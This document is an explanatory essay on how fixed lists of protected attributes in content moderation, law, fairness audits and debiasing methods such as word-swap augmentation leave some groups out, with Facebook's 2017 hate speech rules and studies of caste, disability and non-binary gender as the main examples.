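# Interventions built on a fixed list of categories and who they leave out

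## What a fixed list of categories is and how one can leave people out

In work on the fairness and safety of artificial intelligence (AI), a fixed list of categories is a set of attributes, groups, words or harms that someone writes down before applying a method and that the method does not change. An attribute is a characteristic by which people can be sorted, such as religion or age, and a group is everyone who shares one value of it, such as Muslims or people over sixty. A protected attribute is one that a law, policy or method singles out for equal treatment. Developers compare how a system treats the groups on their list, correct the differences they find, and block the kinds of content that appear on a list of harms. A group that the list does not name, called an unlisted group, gets no such check.

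Facebook's 2017 hate speech rules are a convenient first example because human reviewers applied them, and a leak made both the lists and the rule for using them public.

### Facebook's rules in 2017

*Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*, Angwin and Grassegger's (2017) investigation for the American news organisation ProPublica, described a slide that Facebook used to train its reviewers. The slide asked which group the rules protected out of female drivers, Black children and white men, and the correct answer was white men.

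Facebook's reviewers worked from two lists, reproduced in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. The protected attributes were sex, race, religious affiliation, ethnicity, national origin, sexual orientation, gender identity, and serious disability or disease. The unprotected ones were social class, occupation, continental origin, political ideology, appearance, age, religions and countries. Religions and countries were on the second list because Facebook let users attack Christianity, for example, but not Christians. Facebook reportedly left out age, class, occupation and similar categories because it considered them less central to a person's identity (Huddleston, 2017, *Facebook’s Hate Speech Rules Make ‘White Men’ a Protected Group*).

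A reviewer first had to decide whether a post contained an attack. *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, a ProPublica follow-up from later in 2017, lists the seven kinds Facebook recognised: calls for exclusion, calls for violence, calls for segregation, degrading generalisations, dismissals, curses and slurs. The reviewer then looked at how the post described its target. "White men" combines race and sex, both on the protected list, so the reviewer had to delete an attack on them. "Black children" combines race with age, which was not on the list. Facebook called a group a subset if its description included even one unprotected attribute, and users had much more freedom in what they wrote about subsets.

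The rule protected the target of a post if and only if every attribute the post used to describe that target was on the list of protected attributes. Adding an unprotected attribute to a description therefore removed protection, and no further detail could restore it. An attack on Black people broke the rules, but the same attack on Black children did not, even though Black children are also Black people. The Week's *Facebook teaches its censors to protect 'white men' from hate speech* gives another example, in which Irish women were protected but Irish teens were not.

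It is less clear how much abuse of subsets Facebook allowed. Gizmodo's *Leaked Facebook Rules Reveal Why It Won't Protect Black Children* read the slides as still forbidding calls for violence, exclusion or segregation against a subset. Yet the leading example in Angwin and Grassegger is a call for violence. Clay Higgins, a US congressman, wrote of "radicalized" Muslims, "Kill them all". According to the reporters, reviewers left the post up because radicalised Muslims are a subset. The reviewers may have made a mistake, as Facebook conceded 22 errors when ProPublica asked about 49 decisions that readers had disputed. Neither article disputes that users could insult Black children in words that they could not use about white men.

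Facebook does not seem to have left Black children unprotected on purpose. A person familiar with the decision told Angwin and Grassegger that the company left subsets unprotected because some of them, such as female drivers, did not seem especially sensitive, and because the default was to allow speech. Facebook then applied a rule that made sense for jokes about female drivers to every description of the same form. Monika Bickert, its head of global policy management, defended the rules as an attempt to apply one standard worldwide and conceded that they did not always produce perfect outcomes. The law professor Danielle Citron objected that such colour-blind rules "protect the people who least need it".

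The day before the leak, Facebook published its own account in *Hard Questions* (Allan, 2017), which gave almost the same list of protected characteristics but not the rule for combining them. A reader who saw only the list would have assumed that Black children were protected, because the list includes race. Readers need both the list and the procedure for applying it to know whom it leaves out.

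### The rules since 2017

Facebook changed both. ProPublica reported that it added age after the investigation but still allowed attacks on poor children, beautiful women or Indian taxi drivers. *Scope Creep* (2023), a history of platform policies by the free-expression think tank The Future of Free Speech, says age entered the published rules later, in March 2020, and only for posts that pair it with another protected characteristic. Reviewers may have been using the new category for more than two years before it appeared in the published rules. According to the same history, caste and immigration status were on the list by 2018, and occupation was added in September 2020, again only in combination. *Scope Creep* calls it unclear why age and occupation must be paired with another characteristic at all.

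The current text, *Hateful Conduct* from Facebook's parent company Meta, names ten protected characteristics: race, caste, ethnicity, religious affiliation, national origin, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious disease. Age counts when it appears with one of these. Non-protected characteristics "such as occupation" get "some protections" on the same condition, but Meta does not specify which. The word "serious" still applies to disease but no longer to disability.

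Under this wording, white men remain protected and Black children become protected, because age now counts when it is combined with race. Female drivers get some protection if driving is treated as an occupation, but the wording doesn't specify how much. Poor children appear to remain unprotected, as they were in 2017, because neither class nor age is a protected characteristic by itself and each counts only alongside one that is. Old people attacked only for their age appear to be unprotected for the same reason.

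The list only partly covers refugees, migrants, immigrants and asylum seekers. In 2017 Facebook called migrants "quasi-protected", and its training documents allowed users to describe them as "filthy" but not as "filth". Today Meta protects them from its first tier of attacks, which includes comparisons to animals and allegations of violent crime, but not from the second, which includes insults and calls for exclusion.

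The treatment of subsets has also changed. Early versions in the change log, which goes back to May 2018, protected "all subsets" of a protected group from the worst attacks, except those that a post describes as violent or sexual criminals. The current version also excludes groups described as "representing less than half of a group". Nine years after the leak, protection can still depend on whether a reader takes a sentence to be about a whole group or part of one. In September 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* on a deepfake in which a Scottish councillor appears to welcome refugees even if they commit rape. Meta had left the video up because it said the video accused only some refugees. The majority of the Board read it as an accusation against refugees as a whole and ordered its removal, while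 a minority thought its target was the councillor's supposed opinions.

A place on the list does not guarantee equal protection either. When Meta rewrote the policy in January 2025, it kept all ten characteristics but began to allow allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, Fortune (2025) reported. Such allegations remained a violation for the other characteristics. Meta also dropped comparisons of women to property and references to transgender people as "it" from the policy's examples of banned speech. Enforcement can also give some listed groups priority. In December 2020, according to press reports that The Future of Free Speech summarises, Facebook adjusted its detection software to prioritise attacks on Black people over attacks on white people, men and Americans, although the published list still treated every race alike.

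### Parity and debiasing

Facebook's rules concerned what people may say about a group, while much of the work on AI fairness uses statistics to measure what a system does to a group. Parity means that some statistic is approximately equal across groups. Debiasing means changing data, a model or its outputs to reduce unequal treatment along a chosen attribute.

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on 1,000 loan applications, and its list of protected attributes contains only sex. The table groups these invented applicants once by sex and once by age.

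| Group | Applicants | Approved before debiasing | Approved after debiasing by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 500 | 250 (50%) | 300 (60%) |
| Men | 500 | 350 (70%) | 300 (60%) |
| Under 60 | 800 | 560 (70%) | 560 (70%) |
| 60 and over | 200 | 40 (20%) | 40 (20%) |

Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, present a widely applicable set of tools from IBM for such calculations. One of its measures, the statistical parity difference, is the approval rate of one group minus that of the other:

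P(approved | woman) − P(approved | man)

Before debiasing, this difference is 50% − 70% = −20 percentage points, and afterwards it is zero. Another measure, disparate impact, is the ratio of the two rates, which rises from 0.71 to 1. By either measure, the lender has reached parity between women and men. It did so by approving 50 more women under 60 and 50 fewer men under 60, so the 50-point gap between younger and older applicants is unchanged. In practice, a correction could widen or narrow that gap, and a lender that compares approval rates only by sex would not find out.

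Approval rates are only one possible statistic. Among applicants who would repay, one can compare the share the model approves (the true positive rate), and among those who would default, the share it approves (the false positive rate). Bellamy and colleagues cite a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and a proof that no system can satisfy all of them at once. Choosing a statistic is therefore a separate decision from choosing whom to compare.

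The user sets the list when loading the data, by specifying which columns hold protected attributes and which values of them mark the privileged group, the one with a historical advantage. The toolkit's debiasing algorithms can then alter the data before training, the training itself, or the finished model's predictions, and at every stage they work with the attributes the user named. Bellamy and colleagues give race, gender, caste and religion as examples and add that protected attributes are not universal but depend on the application, which is sensible but leaves the choice to the user.

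### Three ways of being left out

The simplest way a list can leave people out is by omitting an attribute. The invented lender's list omitted age, so its fairness report does not include the 160 older applicants it refused. Facebook's protected list omitted social class in 2017, and Meta's omits it now. The obvious remedy is to add the attribute, but that requires someone to think of it and have the data.

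A list can also include an attribute but leave out some of its values. Facebook's 2017 list covered only "serious" disability, so it did not protect someone with a milder one. Sex is the only attribute the lender checks, but the table has no row for an applicant recorded as neither a woman nor a man. Pooling values has a similar effect. If a user of a fairness toolkit marks Christians as the privileged group and compares them with everyone else combined, a high approval rate for Hindus can hide a low one for Muslims. These omissions are harder to notice from outside than a missing attribute, because "religion" and "disability" do appear on the list.

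A list can also leave people out when nobody checks combinations of its categories. A lender may approve women and men at equal rates, and Black and white applicants at equal rates, yet still refuse most Black women. This is possible because Black women make up only part of each group the lender compares. They are an intersectional group, one whose members share values of two or more attributes. Every attribute and value here is already on the list, so adding entries would not help. The lender has to change which groups it compares.

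Facebook's 2017 rule did not have this last gap for listed attributes, since it covered any combination of them, Black women as much as white men. It failed when a group was defined by both a listed attribute and an unlisted one. Black children were unprotected because age was not on the list and because one unlisted attribute cancelled the protection of the rest. Facebook could have protected them by changing either. Adding age to the list did not protect Indian taxi drivers. A rule that one listed attribute is enough would have covered them as well, but it would also have protected many descriptions, such as female drivers, that Facebook had meant to leave open to jokes and complaints.

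### Where the list enters in AI methods

Four families of methods for making AI systems fair or safe depend on such lists. Word-swap augmentation (called counterfactual data augmentation in the literature) adds copies of training texts with identity words swapped, such as "he" for "she", and its list is the set of word pairs. Bias-subspace methods find and remove one or more directions in a model's internal vectors (the rows of numbers that represent words and sentences) that appear to encode an attribute. Their list is the set of example words or labels that developers use to calculate those directions. Attribute classifiers are models that predict a person's sex, race or other attribute, so that developers can compare groups or train a second model to stop encoding the attribute. Their list is the set of labels they can assign. A harm taxonomy is a list of kinds of harmful content that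 developers use to train or test a safety filter, often a guard model, which is a separate model that labels conversations safe or unsafe. Its entry for hate speech may contain another list, of protected attributes, much like the one Facebook's reviewers had in 2017.

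## How categories get onto a list and which ones are usually missing

Most developers take their list of groups to compare from an anti-discrimination law, the labels already in a dataset, or an earlier benchmark, which is a standard test that other researchers can reuse. The people who wrote the law, collected the data or built the benchmark had their own reasons for including some groups and not others, and a developer who copies their list leaves out the same groups.

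### Legal lists

Decker, Wegner and Leicht-Scholten (2024) observe in *Challenging “Subgroup Fairness”* that fairness metrics commonly test an algorithm on the attributes named in law. Their examples are Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, the European Union's non-discrimination article and Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

Title VII forbids employers to discriminate against anyone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". The list is closed, so a court cannot add a sixth attribute. Congress has protected other attributes through separate statutes, including age (40 and over) in 1967 and disability in 1990. Courts can also read a listed word more broadly. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender discriminates because of sex. A developer who copied the five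 listed attributes would therefore leave out sexual orientation, even though Title VII protects gay workers.

The main European texts have open lists, in which the named grounds are examples. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination "on any ground such as" those it names, from sex and race to property and birth, and ends its list with "or other status". Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names. Wolters (2024) counts 17 of them in *Beyond Silos*, including disability, age and sexual orientation. In *Kiyutin v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights applied Article 14 to a man whom Russia had refused a residence permit because he had HIV, although the article mentions neither HIV nor health.

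Article 14's open list covers only the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights. The EU directives that bind private employers have closed lists, and in *Chacón Navas* (2006) the EU's Court of Justice refused to add sickness to one of them. EU legislation also generally treats each ground separately, according to Wolters, much as a US court did in the *DeGraffenreid* case when Black women sued General Motors.

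An open list is also hard to turn into software. Article 14's "other status" can cover a group that nobody thought of, but only after one of its members brings a case. A lender cannot calculate an approval rate for "other status", so someone has to choose the categories before the program runs, which makes the list as closed as Title VII's.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is a legal list written with software in mind. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test it each year and must publish a summary of the results. The city's rules tell the auditor what to calculate:

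impact ratio = selection rate of a category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category

If a tool selects 50% of white men and 30% of Hispanic women, and no category has a higher selection rate than white men, the ratio for Hispanic women is 0.6. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

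The auditor must compare the sexes, then racial and ethnic categories, then combinations of the two. The law goes further than most by requiring combinations, but it lets an audit omit age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, all of which the city's human rights law protects. An audit could therefore miss a hiring tool with the same 50-point age gap as the invented lender in the previous section.

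The rules also let an auditor leave out the impact ratio for a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, although the summary must explain why and still give that category's size and selection rate. The summary gives the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown but leaves them out of its comparisons. The categories come from a form that large US employers file with the federal government, and they are broad. "Asian" includes applicants of Chinese, Filipino and Indian descent, and does not separate those of Indian descent by caste.

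### Labels and benchmarks

A developer can compare groups only if the data record who belongs to them. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) explains that many widely available datasets focus on traits such as ethnicity, or on what governments record and regulate, such as legal gender, income and profession. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) notes that many large image collections have no group labels. It adds that survey respondents may misreport their religion, political affiliation or sexual orientation, so even recorded attributes can be unreliable.

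Benchmarks pass their categories on more directly, because researchers reuse the questions. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, gives a model a short story about two people and a question about them. In the ambiguous version, the story doesn't contain enough evidence to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". A model that says the old man is the one with a bad memory, for example, is relying on a stereotype. The other version supplies the answer, to test whether a stereotype overrides the evidence. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a framework for testing models in Indian contexts, points out that BBQ and two similar benchmarks, WinoBias and StereoSet, use US English social categories. *BharatBBQ* adapts the format to India in eight languages, with 13 categories, three of them intersectional.

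A list can also lose categories when it is reused. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) took questions from BBQ and *BharatBBQ* and replaced explicit labels such as "Muslim" with cues such as "prays namaz". The researchers kept a cue only if human annotators largely agreed on which group it indicated. No cue for race passed, so they removed that whole dimension, and they removed non-binary gender and British nationality for the same reason. The remaining dimensions were age, gender, region, religion, caste and socioeconomic status. A developer who adopts these six as a list will also leave out race, whether or not they need implicit cues.

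### Which groups researchers have studied

Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed ten years of research on AI bias in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*. They searched the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics and the proceedings of three large conferences, screened 727 papers by hand and analysed the 189 that studied bias related to human identity. A paper can count in more than one row of the table.

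| Attribute studied | Papers out of 189 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 151 | 79.9% |
| Race or ethnicity | 57 | 30.2% |
| Age | 39 | 20.6% |
| Religion | 36 | 19.1% |
| Nationality | 25 | 13.2% |

Ghosh and Wilson found 58 papers that studied only gender. Among the few on less common subjects, they mention two on caste and one on speech recognition for people who stutter. They screened only the first 250 search results for two of the conferences, so the shares are approximate.

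The papers often explain their choice, mostly on practical grounds. Large datasets with gender labels exist, which makes gender one of the easiest biases to study. Of the 151 papers on gender, 138 considered only women and men, and 114 of those acknowledged this as a limitation. Several cited the available datasets as the reason, and one cited existing benchmarks. Others used gender as a running example and left other attributes to future work. That would be reasonable if a method that works for gender also worked for caste or disability, but that needs testing.

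Research on AI safety mentions people even less often. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, took the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and used a language model to identify the safety and ethics papers and code what each one covered. Of 2,182 safety papers, 246 (11.3%) mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of 4,226 ethics papers. Eight safety papers mention race, six of them only incidentally, and none names Black communities. The share of safety papers that mention harm to people barely changed as the field grew, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25.

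Silva and Oduro's result follows partly from their definitions. They defined safety as work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, and assigned most studies of social bias in language models to ethics. They did not count a generic reference to "harmful content" as harm to people, and their method would also miss a paper that discusses race only in its body. The study therefore cannot establish that safety researchers ignore race. A separate measure is harder to attribute to the definitions because it doesn't depend on how the model classified each paper. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

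Companies' frameworks for managing the risks of advanced models suggest that companies do not give both fields' concerns equal weight, so this division of labour may be harmful. Most of the frameworks set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, at which the company must act, but set none for discrimination. Silva and Oduro identify two exceptions: NVIDIA's framework covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

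### Caste

Caste is a hereditary system of social rank, and people at the bottom of it, including Dalits, still face discrimination in South Asia and in communities abroad. Research on bias in computing has almost entirely neglected caste, according to *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), even though Article 15 of India's constitution names it next to religion, race and sex, and the Indian government sorts castes into legal classes for affirmative action. Most developers copied their lists of categories from elsewhere. Even in India, no binding rule requires companies to audit AI for caste bias, and datasets rarely have a caste column, although surnames and occupations can reveal caste, according to *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026).

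Seth and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, for 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, and compared the castes and religions in them with official population figures. Dominant groups appeared far more often than their share of the population would predict. Asking for "another" or "a different" story only sometimes reduced this imbalance.

Newer models have the same kind of problem. Vedula and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them from 2025 and early 2026, and scored their answers to ambiguous questions as follows:

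bias = (1 − A) × (2s − 1)

Here A is the share of questions that the model correctly answers with "unknown", and s is the share of its other answers that fit the stereotype. A model scores 0 if it never guesses or if its guesses lean neither way, and 1 if it always guesses the stereotype. When cues only hinted at identity, the eight models with downloadable weights averaged 0.60 for caste, 0.43 for socioeconomic status, 0.30 for age, 0.15 for region and 0.11 for religion. With fairness instructions and five worked examples, the caste score fell to 0.23, still more than four times the score for any other attribute. Without that help, two of the three closed models showed less caste bias but still some, with Claude 4.5 Haiku scoring 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15.

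Caste may score worst because developers left it off their lists, but the experiment cannot establish that. The caste questions came from a different benchmark from the others, and only ten annotators checked the caste cues. Caste stereotypes may also be stronger in the text models learn from. Still, the result shows that success on the usual attributes is poor evidence of success on caste.

Telling a model to disregard caste may not be enough either. *Sima AIunty* (2026), an audit of models acting as matchmakers, found that caste-linked differences persisted after the models were told to ignore caste labels. Some harms would never appear in a score for stereotypes. When the Center for the Study of Organized Hate asked three models to polish professional biographies, Google's Gemini deleted the word "Dalit" from the biography of a researcher who had used it to describe himself. The audit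 was small and gave no counts, so it does not show how often this happens.

### Disability

Most modern legal lists include disability, so its absence from audits needs a different explanation. One cause is a US law, the Americans with Disabilities Act, which generally bars employers from asking applicants about disabilities before making an offer. This protects applicants, but it also leaves auditors without the data they need to compare applicants with and without disabilities.

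Disability is also a very mixed category. A speech recognition system may fail people who stutter but work well for wheelchair users. A single row for "disabled" would average the two groups, while a row for each condition would often contain too few people for a reliable rate. In New York, many such rows would fall below the 2% threshold. A benchmark avoids the privacy problem because it uses invented people. *IndiCASA* (2025), a dataset for measuring stereotypes in the Indian context, found consistently high disability bias across the models it tested and lower religion bias in most of them.

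### Non-binary gender

Gender is the most studied attribute, but non-binary is missing from its values, partly because non-binary pronouns are rare in the text models learn from. In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) counted pronouns in the English Wikipedia of March 2021. "He" appeared over 15 million times and "she" 4.8 million times, but "xe" only 4,500 times and "ze" 7,400 times. Even those last two counts were inflated, since "xe" was mostly the name of an organisation and "ze" mostly a Polish word.

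They then tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Each test gave the model a sentence with a person's name and possessive pronoun, such as "their" or "xir", and asked it to fill in the missing pronoun in the next sentence. BERT got "he" right 86% of the time, "she" 79% and "they" 52%. It never got "xe" or "ze" right, even though the first sentence showed which pronoun to use. BERT is old, but some tests still leave out non-binary people, who were removed from *ImplicitBBQ* in 2026.

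Adding a third gender category only partly solves the problem. Dev and colleagues surveyed 19 non-binary people who knew something about AI, and report that respondents saw being treated as one uniform third category as harmful. Some non-binary people use "they", others use "he" or "she", and a person's gender or pronouns can change over time. Dev and colleagues conclude that any set of fixed, separate gender categories will marginalise someone. They acknowledge that their sample was small and almost entirely white, but this conclusion does not depend on the sample. Auditors still need some categories to compare error rates, though, and using three is better than using two.

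### Sexual orientation

Sexual orientation is usually missing because nobody has recorded it, and Tomasev and colleagues give several reasons. Survey designers sometimes did not think to ask. In other cases, privacy law restricts collecting the data, or a leak could expose gay people to dismissal, prosecution or violence. Sometimes orientation may not be measurable at all, since it can change over time and its categories differ between cultures.

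Adding a survey question about sexual orientation would help where people can answer safely, but elsewhere it could put them at risk. Guessing someone's orientation from other data may be wrong and can also out them. But leaving orientation out of the records can hide a model's failures. Tomasev and colleagues describe a model for predicting HIV infections that, on validation data, identified 46.4% of future cases among men and none among women. The researchers could discover this failure because the records included sex. If a similar model failed bisexual patients, researchers could not detect it from records without sexual orientation.

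### Which groups ought to count

Better data would not settle which groups belong on a list. Decker and colleagues give the example of a mathematics job, where most people would accept selection by mathematical skill and reject selection by gender. Before anyone can list protected attributes, someone has to decide which grounds for selection are acceptable, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about that.

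In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen uses social salience to decide which categories count. A group is socially salient if people's perception of who belongs to it affects how they treat one another across many areas of life. Race and sex meet this test, unlike eye colour. An employer who turns away green-eyed applicants treats them badly, but landlords, police officers and teachers will rarely do the same, so the harm does not build up.

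Software can repeatedly harm people whom nobody thinks of as a group, such as those who fill in credit applications late at night. If a credit model gives these applicants lower scores and every lender buys that model, they will be refused everywhere. Salience also depends on who is looking. Many Indian engineers in California easily notice caste, but most of their American colleagues, who may be the ones writing the list, don't see it.

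Another answer is that a list should name groups with a history of oppression. Silva and Oduro argue that the legacy of slavery and colonialism makes harm to Black people a matter of safety. Decker and colleagues cite Kong's demand that fairness research examine structural oppression instead of combinations of protected attributes. This criterion selects groups, whereas Title VII selects attributes and so protects white workers as well as Black ones. It would have kept Facebook from protecting white men but not Black children.

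Choosing categories by their history of oppression misses groups whose disadvantage is recent. In the 1980s, people with HIV lost jobs and homes within a few years of doctors identifying the disease. Many of them were gay and could point to an older history of persecution, but a haemophiliac infected by a blood transfusion could not. Counting present disadvantage as well as past oppression would require someone to have already collected data on the group, and unlisted groups tend to lack such data.

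*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) goes furthest, arguing that the law should protect "algorithmic groups", the groupings by which AI systems sort people, even when they match no traditional category. Wachter concedes that none of the three legal routes she examines leads directly to this protection. She argues for it anyway because membership in these groups is in practice as hard to escape as an inborn trait, which she calls artificial immutability. She traces it to five sources: opacity, vagueness, instability, involuntariness and invisibility, and the lack of a social concept. The late-night applicants fit well because they do not know that the model has grouped them, the grouping may change with the next update, and no ordinary word exists for what they have in common.

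Artificial immutability keeps the list from being endless, even though every selection rule disadvantages somebody, because it excludes published, stable rules that people can act on. A harder objection is that most of the five sources are faults in how a system makes decisions, and a company could correct them without treating the group any better. If the lender announced that it marks down applications sent after midnight, people who work during the day would apply earlier, but some of those on night shifts would still be refused.

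## Word-swap lists

Word-swap augmentation is the simplest of the four families of methods, and its list is the easiest to inspect. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as counterfactual data augmentation. A model trained on text where "he" appears near "doctor" far more often than "she" learns to associate doctors with men. If every such text is paired with a copy in which the gendered words are swapped, the two pronouns appear near "doctor" equally often and the model cannot learn that difference.

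The method needs a list of word pairs, such as he–she and king–queen, and a set of training texts.

1. A program scans a text for words on the list.
2. It replaces each one it finds with its partner.
3. It adds the altered copy to the training data beside the original, with the same label.
4. It repeats this for every text, and developers train the model on the enlarged set.

In symbols, the new data are

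D′ = D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}

where D is the original data, x is a text, y is its label or correct answer, and c is the swap. Keeping y the same builds in an assumption about fairness, that the right answer should not depend on which word of a pair appears.

Here is what happens to three invented sentences with Lu and colleagues' list.

| Original | Altered copy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
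| The waiter said he was late. | The waitress said she was late. | Both words have partners |
| The Dalit applicant did not get the flat. | The Dalit applicant did not get the flat. | No word is on the list |
| She has a Bachelor of Science. | He has a Spinster of Science. | "Bachelor" has a partner, but in another sense |

The last error occurs in practice. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) prints a biography in which a swap changed Amy to Frank and her Bachelor of Science to a "Spinster of Science". Anyone who reads a sample of the output will notice mistakes like this. The failure in the sentence about the Dalit applicant is harder to catch because the copy reads well, but it leaves whatever the training texts associate with Dalits unchanged.

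### From 124 pairs to 5,000 names

Lu and colleagues picked their word pairs by hand, and *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) puts the number at 124. To measure bias, Lu and colleagues gave template sentences such as "The doctor ran because he was late" to coreference systems, which work out which words refer to the same person. They compared how strongly each system linked "doctor" to "he" and to "she", and averaged the size of the difference over a list of occupations. Swapping reduced this bias by 66% in one system and 68% in another, with almost no change in accuracy. In a small language model, the plain swap reduced bias by 85% and a more careful one reduced it by 46%.

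These effects are large, but the test sentences differed only in words on the swap list. Lu and colleagues expected the plain swap to completely remove the bias they were measuring. Their results therefore show that the method works for listed words, but not how it affects other words.

The more careful swap left words that referred to a named person unchanged, so that "Queen Elizabeth" would not become "King Elizabeth". Hall Maudslay and colleagues noticed that this could make gender bias worse. A text that calls Tom "a successful and powerful executive" enters the training data twice, with "he" both times, which strengthens the link between men and executives.

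They solved this by swapping names too. They took the 2,500 most common names of each gender from US Social Security records and paired names that were about equally frequent and about equally specific to one gender. Pairing James with the much rarer Sybil, for example, would have put Sybil almost entirely in sentences originally written about men. They also altered a random half of the documents in place instead of adding altered copies, because duplicating every text distorts word frequencies.

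To test this, Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector based on the words that appear near it. They then looked at the 1,000 words that had been most strongly associated with either gender before the swaps. After swaps that included names, a measure of how much these words clustered by gender fell by 58% on news text and 39% on Wikipedia. Swaps without names did significantly worse. However, a classifier could still recover the original gender association of such words with 88.9% accuracy on Wikipedia. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that some of what remains may be harmless, since "engineer" and "car" are related for reasons other than gender. Still, a list of 5,000 names left much of the pattern in place, even though gender is the attribute researchers have studied most.

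### What does not fit in a pair

Word pairs suit an attribute with two values because each word has one partner, and swapping twice restores the original. Six racial categories make 15 possible pairs, so someone has to choose which of the other five groups to put into each sentence or add a copy of the sentence for each of them. The vocabularies of different groups also may not match word for word. To turn a Christian wedding into a Hindu one, a program would have to change the priest, the building and the vows together.

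Even listing two values for a category is not always enough. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues noticed in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) that English speakers say "transgender athletes" but usually just "athletes" for everyone else. Replacing "transgender" with "cisgender" produces a phrase that people mostly use when discussing transgender people, so the altered text is still about them.

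Singular "they" does not fit into a word-swap list because it has the same form as plural "they". A list that paired "he" with "they" would produce "they was late" unless the program also corrected the verb, and it would change every plural "they" to "he". Lu and colleagues' list does not include "they", so "The waiter said they were late" becomes "The waitress said they were late". This changes the job title of someone who may be non-binary but does nothing to balance how the data represents non-binary people. Hall Maudslay and colleagues acknowledge that strict pairs impose a gender binary. They add that "uterus" and "breastfeed" have no natural counterpart, and that pairing "manager" with "manageress" treats "manager" as a male word although it has become neutral.

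Name lists depend on whose names have been counted. The Social Security records cover people born in the United States, so many names that are common in Nigeria or Bangladesh will not be among the 2,500 most frequent there. In *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders (2024) give an example of a failed swap in which "Memory received her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" becomes "Memory received his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". They cite it for the errors in the degrees, but the swap also failed on the name. Memory is a fairly common woman's name in Zimbabwe and Malawi, and the program changed the pronoun but not the name, either because the list lacked it or because the software took it for an ordinary noun. Developers could add names from other countries, but only where someone has recorded them by gender.

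Word-swap lists cannot cover groups that writers identify by description. Changing "He has used a wheelchair since the accident" to "She has used a wheelchair since the accident" balances gender but does nothing about disability. Adding "wheelchair" to the list would not help, because the word has no counterpart to swap in. The same is true of "people who came here by boat" and of the earlier example, someone who "prays namaz".

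The ease of pairing also affects which groups researchers try to help. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that a model reveals little about any one person's data. In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning small language models with differential privacy left them with more gender, racial and religious bias than ordinary fine-tuning did. They then showed that swapping words for women and men reduced the added gender bias, but they did not test swaps for race or religion.

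### Testing words that were not on the list

A swap list could still protect unlisted groups if a model trained on some identity words also learned to disregard others. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a toxicity classifier, a model that estimates how likely a comment is to be rude or abusive. The untreated classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance.

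They started with 50 identity terms, used 35 in training and held out 12 single words (the other three terms were two-word phrases). They then compared three treatments, which all used the 35 terms. Blinding replaces every listed term with the same placeholder, so the classifier knows that a comment mentions an identity but not which one. Augmentation adds copies with the terms exchanged. The third treatment is a penalty during training, which Garg and colleagues call counterfactual logit pairing. It adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

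J + λ × |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here J is the ordinary error, g is the classifier's raw score before conversion to a probability, x′ is the comment with its identity terms swapped, and λ sets the weight given to the difference in scores. Unlike augmentation, which only adds both versions to the training data, the penalty directly increases the training loss when their scores differ.

The table gives the average change in the predicted probability of toxicity when one identity term replaces another in a short, non-toxic comment.

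| Treatment | 35 listed terms | 12 held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Blinding | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Blinding removed the entire gap for listed terms but did not help with held-out ones. The penalty removed almost 99% of the gap for listed terms and about 16% for held-out terms. Augmentation did little for either group, and on a separate set of artificial non-toxic sentences it increased the gap for listed terms from 0.180 to 0.226.

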